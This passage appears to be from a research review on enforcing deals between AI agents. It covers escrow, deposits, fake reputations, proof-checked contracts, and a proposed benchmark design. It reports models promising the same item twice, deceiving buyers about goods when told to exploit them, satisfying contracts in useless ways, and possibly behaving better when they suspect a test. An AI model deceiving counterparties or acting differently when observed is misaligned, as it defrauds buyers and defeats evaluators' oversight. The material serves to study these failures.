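Now suppose the buyer has seven days after approval to dispute a report. If it detects half of the worthless reports that the evaluator approved, always gets a refund for them, and never disputes a good one, the chance of payment for a worthless report falls to 15%, and the left side rises to 33.6. Alternatively, the provider could post a $3 deposit that it forfeits if the evaluator rejects its work.

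| Arrangement | Provider's average profit from a good report | From a worthless report |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | $10.80 | $12.40 |
| Evaluator and dispute window | $10.80 | $5.20 |
| Evaluator and $3 deposit | $10.35 | $10.30 |
| Evaluator that approves everything | $18.00 | $46.00 |

The week's delay does little harm because the escrow service still holds the money. If the provider had received the payment first and had a 40% chance of disappearing before anyone could recover it, the expected penalty would fall from $33.60 to about $20, too little to deter cheating.

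The dispute window works only if most false complaints fail. If buyers get refunds on more than about 14% of the good reports the evaluator approved, cheating becomes the better choice again.

The fixed evaluation fee makes this arrangement impractical for very small purchases. At $1.50, it would be more than four times the average x402 payment.

### Deposits and reputations

In the *ERC-8183* discussion forum, one contributor proposes that evaluators also post deposits, which they would lose for consistently bad decisions. The loss would have to exceed what an evaluator could gain from corruption. Assigning evaluators at random would stop clients from choosing a friendly one. Someone would still have to decide which decisions were bad.

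A good reputation works like a deposit because an agent that cheats loses future business. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can either protect its reputation or cheat once and start again under a new identity. They argue that a better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but also lets it steal more because customers trust it with more money.

Suppose an established agent earns $100 a week, while a newcomer earns $20 a week for its first ten weeks. Starting again as a newcomer would cost the established agent $800, ignoring discounting. That would deter it from stealing $500 in prepayments but not $1,000. A $250 deposit would raise the total loss to $1,050. But Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort an agent puts into it.

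The calculation changes if the agent can quickly fake a new reputation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, a public system of identities and reviews for agents, on three blockchains up to May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of reviews contained no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Reviewers could submit almost any number as a rating, and the system averaged them, so one extreme rating could greatly raise or lower an agent's score. Submitting a rating typically cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents.

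Xiong and colleagues also flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as probably coordinated because their accounts were first funded by a common source. The method may also flag some unrelated reviewers who share a source. If fake reviews let the agent in the example rebuild its reputation in one week instead of ten, starting again would cost it $80 instead of $800.

### Suing the principal

Contract law avoids the problem of disposable identities by holding the principal responsible, so shutting down the agent doesn't end the liability. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) note in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a legal person, but the people or companies behind it may be liable for what it does.

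However, the claim has to be worth more than the cost of finding and suing the principal. A manufacturer may well sue a known supplier over a large order, but a buyer that loses $50 to an anonymous agent almost certainly won't, so p is close to zero even if the law is on the buyer's side. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain system that links every agent to a responsible person and passes sanctions on to that person. This could make principals easier to find, but the parties would still need a cheap way to settle small claims.

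### Checking each action before it runs

Escrow, deposits and lawsuits respond to a breach after it happens. Proof-Carrying Contracts, which Ciliberto and colleagues proposed in October 2026, would instead block any action that could break the contract. The process has four steps:

1. The parties sign a contract in a formal language. It states which conditions must hold at all times, what counts as completing the job and what happens if the job isn't completed.
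2. The agent doing the work runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock. It can affect the outside world only through the tools that the contract allows.
3. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it submits a mathematical proof that the action can't break the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is correct.
4. When the agent proves that the job is complete, the Airlock releases the payment without asking the client. If the deadline comes first, it refunds the client.

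In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the designated consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 payment for the agency. The family gets the €300 back unless the agent books all three nights and obtains a visa within 30 days.

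Let s be the situation before an action and i the details of the action, such as the hotel and price. D(i, s, s′) means that the action could lead to situation s′, and C(s′) means that s′ respects the contract. The central part of what the agent must prove is

D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′) for every s′.

For example, if the agent has already committed €1,500, it can't make a booking that might cost €510 including fees, even if the final bill would probably be lower. When the agent can't see the whole situation, its proof must cover every starting situation that fits what it can see.

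Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold from start to finish, even if the agent is malicious. This requires a reliable proof checker, an Airlock that works as specified, and tool descriptions that include everything the tools might do. The penalty F then doesn't matter for actions the contract covers, because a breach never occurs.

Most of the effort goes into writing the contract, describing the tools and finding the proofs. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. If the agent can't find a proof in time, the Airlock blocks the action even if it is harmless. Ready-made contracts and tool descriptions could reduce the work, but Ciliberto and colleagues leave the practical evaluation to later research, so it isn't clear whether the method would be affordable for a $50 purchase.

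The guarantee also covers only what the parties wrote down. If a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, an agent can satisfy it by booking them for different dates, which makes the trip useless. In CT-Bench, simpler contracts enforced by software had a similar weakness, as they often left out moves that the players needed.

Quality is also hard to enforce. In the travel contract, a language model that both parties chose in advance rates the hotels, and the contract treats its rating as correct. A hotel could write its description to win a high rating from that model without being any better. The method also can't detect when the booking service lists a room that doesn't exist. It therefore still needs something like the evaluator in an ordinary escrow.

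The Airlock also cannot force an agent to finish the job. If the travel agency's agent books two nights and then stops, the family recovers the €300 but may still have to pay for two nights in a hotel.

### What agents do once they have made a deal

Payment records from deployed markets reveal little about whether sellers keep their promises. An x402 settlement shows that money moved, but not whether the buyer received what it paid for. Project Deal can't show whether sellers keep their promises either, because Anthropic had promised that the exchanges would go ahead. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market, covers one transaction at a time, so it can't show how a promise to one buyer affects a later promise to another.

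The most detailed evidence on completed and broken deals comes from *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a second-hand market. For 30 simulated days, 100 agents traded goods based on eBay listings. Each market then ran for seven more days with one of five models controlling 20 of the agents. Accepting an offer did not reserve the item, so a seller could promise the same item twice.

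All five models tried to promise some items to more than one buyer under ordinary instructions, which told them to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. They did this with 71 items across all the markets, while making 1,457 deals. When the prompt added sales targets and deadlines, the number rose to 107, with 1,921 deals. The rate rose only from 4.9 to 5.6 per 100 deals, so much of the increase came from more trading. A platform could prevent most of these breaches by reserving each item once a seller accepts an offer.

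In another version, Wang and colleagues told the tested agents to exploit other traders. In 33.4% of these agents' sales, up from 15.4%, both sides confirmed the sale even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than described. An escrow service that relied on the buyer's confirmation would have released the payment in all of these cases. The share of such sales rose from 14% to 55% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13% to 16% for GPT-5.5. A buyer's risk therefore depends on the seller's model and instructions, and the buyer may be unable to see either.

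These instructions raised the agents' average earnings from $20 to $33 a week. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results assuming that an inspection always reveals a missing or misdescribed item and that the buyer then refuses it. Only 14 of the 370 bad sales remained, all of them shipped items that buyers had confirmed without inspecting. The gain from the instructions fell from about $13 a week to 53 cents. Real inspections would miss some defects, so this is the most that inspection could achieve, but it suggests that checking goods before releasing payment could remove most of the profit from cheating.

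## What the tests can show, and how to design a better one

Because payment records contain little information about broken promises, most evidence about weak enforcement will have to come from experiments. Researchers have built several test suites that could provide this evidence, but each covers only part of the problem.

### What the main suites vary

Melting Pot tests agents that learn by trial and error, not language models. The original suite (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021) had about 85 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250. Developers can train their agents in each simulated environment for as long as they like, but the test pairs the agents with partners they have never encountered. This exposes agents that have learned to cooperate only with their training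 partners. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

The Concordia contest applied the same idea to language model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on entries from 25 teams, all built on the same small model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played games such as the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.43 on average, and only five did significantly better than a baseline agent designed to act rationally. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to those.

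*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five copies of one model share a resource such as a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month. They can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, but the stock shrinks if they take more. The agents talk after each catch, but nothing binds them to what they say. Talking still reduced overuse by 21%. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, preserved the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of runs.

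In the table, "fixed" means that the suite includes a feature but does not vary it.

| Suite | Enforcement | Cost of committing | Delay | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot 2.0 | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Concordia contest | Fixed: none | Fixed: free | Fixed by each scenario | Fixed by each scenario |
| GovSim | Fixed: none | Fixed: free | Fixed: catches become public after each harvest | Omitted |
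| CoopEval | Fixed: certain for contracts and mediators | Fixed: free | Fixed: none for contracts, one round under repetition | Fixed: agents may refuse to sign but can't leave later |
| CT-Bench | Varied: none or automatic | Fixed: free | Fixed: promises fall due on later moves | Fixed: players may refuse to trade, and some can finish alone |
| ContractSim | Fixed: none | Fixed: free | Fixed: payments and deliveries alternate weekly | Fixed: either side may stop performing |
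| FRAIL | Fixed: certain while a commitment lasts | Varied: unpaid, or paid for by the organiser | Varied: length of notice before leaving | Varied: allowed or forbidden |

Each Melting Pot environment has its own rules, but the test protocol varies the partners, not the terms of any commitment. None of the seven suites sets the enforcement probability between 0 and 1 or charges agents a fee for committing.

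### Behaviour that changes with the wording

A small change in enforcement may have only a small effect on behaviour. To detect that effect, researchers have to rule out effects of the same size from details that should not matter.

Such effects can be large. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models in five standard experiments. Listing the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Of the 71 changes that, like this one, presented the same information differently, 8 had a significant effect. Changes to the content of the prompt, such as a new persona or an instruction to reason step by step, had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons.

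Average cooperation rates in studies of people playing the prisoner's dilemma range from 20% to 50%. None of the 12 models fell within that range. Two cooperated at most 7% of the time, and the other ten at least 73%. This difference is a good reason not to assume that findings about people, such as the effects of intermediate enforcement in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment, apply to agents. The results are still useful to a firm that deploys agents, because it needs to know how agents behave whether or not people behave the same way. However, all 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models would behave.

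Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested larger commercial models on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each version of the game, they multiplied every payoff by the same number, which they varied from 0.01 to 1,000. This is like converting dollars into cents, so it wouldn't change how a payoff maximiser plays. Over 10,000 games, however, Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage points between scales, and Grok 4.20's varied by 64, from 27% to 91%. The highest and lowest of ten averages would differ somewhat by chance, but when the researchers randomly reshuffled the scale labels, they almost never got gaps this large.

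This result may explain why breach rates were higher in ContractSim's hotel and AI-hosting versions, where the payments were 100 and 1,000 times larger. It also makes it harder to compare suites that use different units.

Some models do not respond as people do to the difference between a fixed partner and changing ones. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small models with people, who cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% of the time when partners changed. Among the models, cooperation fell by at most 5 points, and two models cooperated more when partners changed. The changing partners had no memory, which may have affected the result. Even so, an experimenter who relies on the threat of lost future business should first check that the agent distinguishes a lasting relationship from a single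 encounter.

### Instructions, partners and judges

CoopEval, ContractSim and CT-Bench all instruct agents to pursue their own payoffs, so an agent that breaks an agreement may be following its instructions. Removing the instruction only partly solves this, because a model's response to other instructions can be just as hard to interpret. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models tested by Han and colleagues cooperated more often when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". Researchers should therefore compare at least three instructions: one to maximise profit, one to carry out the firm's business in the ordinary way, and one to honour agreements.

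Prompts also tend to state every payoff and probability, which few real agents would know. A researcher could show an agent a record of 20 past breaches, six of which were penalized, instead of telling it that 30% of breaches lead to a penalty. Comparing the two versions would show whether the agent responds to enforcement only when the prompt states the probability.

Familiar games create a different problem, because a model may repeat patterns from its training data. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, which may reflect training data about the usual game, where players defect at the end. Changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong is a good way to detect this kind of repetition.

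Bin Tareaf also asked the models to name each experiment from its instructions, and found that whether they could did not predict how they behaved. But recognising a famous game is different from suspecting a test. An agent that suspects a test might keep agreements that it would break in a real market. Searching its written reasoning would reveal the suspicion only if the agent wrote it down. A pilot market with small real payments would provide a better comparison.

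Self-play hides exploitation. If every copy of a model starts keeping agreements at the same level of enforcement, an honest agent never meets one that cheats. GovSim, FRAIL and the experiment by Han and colleagues all rely on self-play. But in one GovSim test, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit to an established group of four GPT-4o agents, and the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. Each rate comes from only 15 runs, so the difference is three runs and could easily be due to chance.

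Other suites have the same difficulty. FRAIL has five runs per combination, so a success rate has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of up to 22 percentage points. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination in CoopEval three times and acknowledge that this may be too few to establish any individual result, so they rely on averages over many combinations. Counting rounds instead of games doesn't solve the problem, because decisions within a game influence one another.

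Finally, three of the suites use one of the models being tested as a judge. Qwen3-235B interprets agreements in CT-Bench, Gemini 3.6 Flash translates ContractSim's contracts into formal terms, and GPT-5.2 classifies the reasons that agents give in CoopEval. Human checks found very few errors in the first two cases. Still, the main results should depend on actions that software can record, and models should judge only questions such as whether a breach was deliberate.

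### A design with 90 combinations

The prisoner's dilemma used throughout, in which mutual cooperation pays each side 2 and mutual defection pays 1, is simple enough for a test of all four conditions together. Suppose two agents running different models may enter an agreement to cooperate. A signer that defects faces a penalty of 4, payable to a third party, with probability p. While a penalty is pending, it has a 10% chance of lapsing in each period, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. If the rules allow exit, a signer that defects can also close its account, which cancels the penalty 40% of the time. The researcher then varies four conditions:

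- **Enforcement probability:** 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.
- **Fee:** 0, 0.5 or 1.2.
- **Delay:** none, three periods or six periods.
- **Exit:** allowed or forbidden.

This makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 combinations, or cells. Statisticians call it a factorial design because it includes every combination of the values. A payoff maximiser that has signed will cooperate if p is above

p\* = 1 / [4(1 − e) × 0.9^d],

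where e is 0.4 if the rules allow exit and 0 if they don't. As before, the fee does not affect this threshold.

| Delay | Threshold without exit | Threshold with exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Three periods | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Six periods | 0.47 | 0.78 |

At p = 0.5, for example, a payoff maximiser would defect only if it could exit and the penalty were delayed. It would honour the agreement if it could exit but the penalty were immediate, or if it could not exit, however long the delay. Changing one condition at a time would miss this. The fees of 0.5 and 1.2 fall on either side of 1, the value to each signer of an agreement that holds. A payoff maximiser would pay the lower fee if it expected the agreement to hold, but would never pay the higher one.

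Each cell needs about 30 games. Repeating one prompt 30 times would mostly measure the randomness in the model's replies, so 30 versions of the prompt would be better. Combining five cover stories, two orders for listing the actions and three payoff scales gives 30 versions. If every cell uses the same versions, the wording can't explain differences between cells, and the researcher can also check whether the order or the scale affects the results.

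The whole test then takes 2,700 games for each model. The standard error of a percentage in one cell is at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percentage points. For a difference between two cells it can reach 13 points, so a gap of less than about 25 points could be chance. The design is much better at measuring overall effects. Each enforcement probability appears in 540 games, which reduces the standard error to about 2 points.

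### What to measure

The researcher should record how often agents sign and how often those that sign comply. The researcher can then plot compliance against p and compare the point where it passes 50% with p\*. Suppose there is no delay or exit, and an agent complies 20% of the time at p = 0.1, 40% at 0.3 and 80% at 0.5. A straight line between the last two points passes 50% at p = 0.35, so this agent needs more enforcement than a payoff maximiser, whose threshold is 0.25. A crossing below 0.25 would mean that the agent often keeps agreements it could profitably break.

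The researcher should make this comparison separately for each model, since an average can hide abrupt switches. Some agents will comply at every value of p, or at none. These agents have no crossing point, and the researcher should report that instead of estimating one.

High compliance can coexist with little benefit, so the test also needs a measure of welfare. Fu and colleagues put the total payoff W on a scale from the worst outcome to the best:

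(W − W_worst) / (W_best − W_worst).

In the prisoner's dilemma, a natural welfare scale runs from 2, the total payoff when both sides defect, to 4, the total when both cooperate. Suppose 60% of pairs pay the fee of 0.5 per player and cooperate, while the rest decline and defect. Compliance is perfect, but each cooperating pair keeps 3 after fees, which is halfway up the scale. Average welfare on this scale is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30% of the gain that free, universal cooperation would achieve over mutual defection. Penalties that go to a third party also reduce the total.

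The researcher should also break the total down by player, because a commitment can help some players and not others, as the paid commitments did in FRAIL.

The researcher can measure losses to exploiters by pairing each agent with a program that signs every agreement and always defects. An agent that pays 0.5 to sign and then cooperates ends with −0.5, compared with 1 if it had declined to sign and defected. If the penalty went to the victim instead, an honest signer would receive 2 on average at p = 0.5 without delay or exit, and end with 1.5. A single round can't show whether an agent learns to protect itself, so this part of the test needs repeated rounds, as in ContractSim's games against exploiters.

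ContractSim also includes a useful correction for cheating, which recalculates each agent's payoff without the gains from periods in which the agent broke the contract. Against a customer that complied as long as the supplier did, Claude Opus 5 earned an average of $54 as a supplier, compared with $49 for a program that kept its contracts. After the correction, Claude's average fell to $41.

### When the agents that sign are not typical

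Compliance among signers can change even if no agent behaves differently after signing. Suppose 40 of 100 agents always keep agreements, and the other 60 break them whenever breaking them pays. In the cells with exit and a three-period delay, the threshold for p is 0.57. At p = 0.3, the expected penalty is about 0.52, all 100 agents sign, and compliance is 40%. At p = 0.5, the expected penalty is about 0.87, which is still too small to make the 60 cooperate, but suppose it leads 40 of them not to sign. Of the 60 agents that do sign, 40 comply, so compliance rises to 67%.

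Stronger enforcement changed only who signed, but a researcher who looked just at signers would conclude that it had made agents more honest. A fee can instead make signers look less honest if it drives away mainly honest agents, as it may have done among people in Casal and colleagues' experiment.

Assigning agreements at random solves this problem. Both agents first state privately whether they would accept. In half the games in each cell, the agreement takes effect only if both said yes. In the other half, the program imposes the agreement and charges the fee whatever they said. Agents learn this rule from the prompt, but not which kind of game they are in. They have a reason to answer truthfully, because their answers may determine whether the agreement takes effect.

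In the example, compliance in the imposed games would be 40% at both values of p, which correctly shows that enforcement had no effect on behaviour after signing. The researcher can also compare agents that said yes with agents that said no under identical terms. All 30 games in a cell can still be used to measure uptake, but only 15 can be used to measure compliance without this bias. If compliance does not depend on the fee, the researcher can combine the three fee levels, which gives 45 games for each combination of the other conditions and a standard error of up to about 7 points.

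*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* provides a precedent for assigning contracts to agents, but agents may treat an imposed agreement as less binding than one they chose. To measure this effect, the researcher could tell some of the agents that accepted an agreement that it would have taken effect even if they had refused.

### Decisions that play never reaches

Imposing agreements also shows what agents would do in cells where nobody signs. Some decisions may still go unobserved. For instance, if no agent ever breaches, the games can't show whether a victim would pay to report a breach, even though agents may be complying because they expect to be reported.

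Bin Tareaf's bargaining experiment shows that testing a model against copies of itself can leave out the most informative cases. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but in one version it gave the responder 40 points. A payoff maximiser should then reject any offer below 40. People often reject offers below about a third of the total, so offers between 30 and 40 distinguish a model that imitates people, which would accept them, from a payoff maximiser, which would not. When copies of the same model made the offers, seven of nine models never received one in that range.

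Bin Tareaf therefore gave responders a fixed set of nine offers from 10 to 50. Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including offers of 10 when it could have had 40 by refusing. The average rejection rate would not have distinguished a model that weighed its options badly from one that ignored them.

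The same approach would work for commitments. A researcher could tell a fresh agent that its partner has just breached and offer it the chance to report the breach at a cost of 0.1, 0.5 or 1, using a new conversation for each cost. The researcher could tell another agent that it has itself breached and must decide whether to close its account. Yao and colleagues used probes of this kind to find out how buyers would treat a seller that had already invested. An agent that only reads about earlier moves may act differently from one that made them, so if some games reach the decision naturally, the researcher should compare the decisions made there with those made in the probes.
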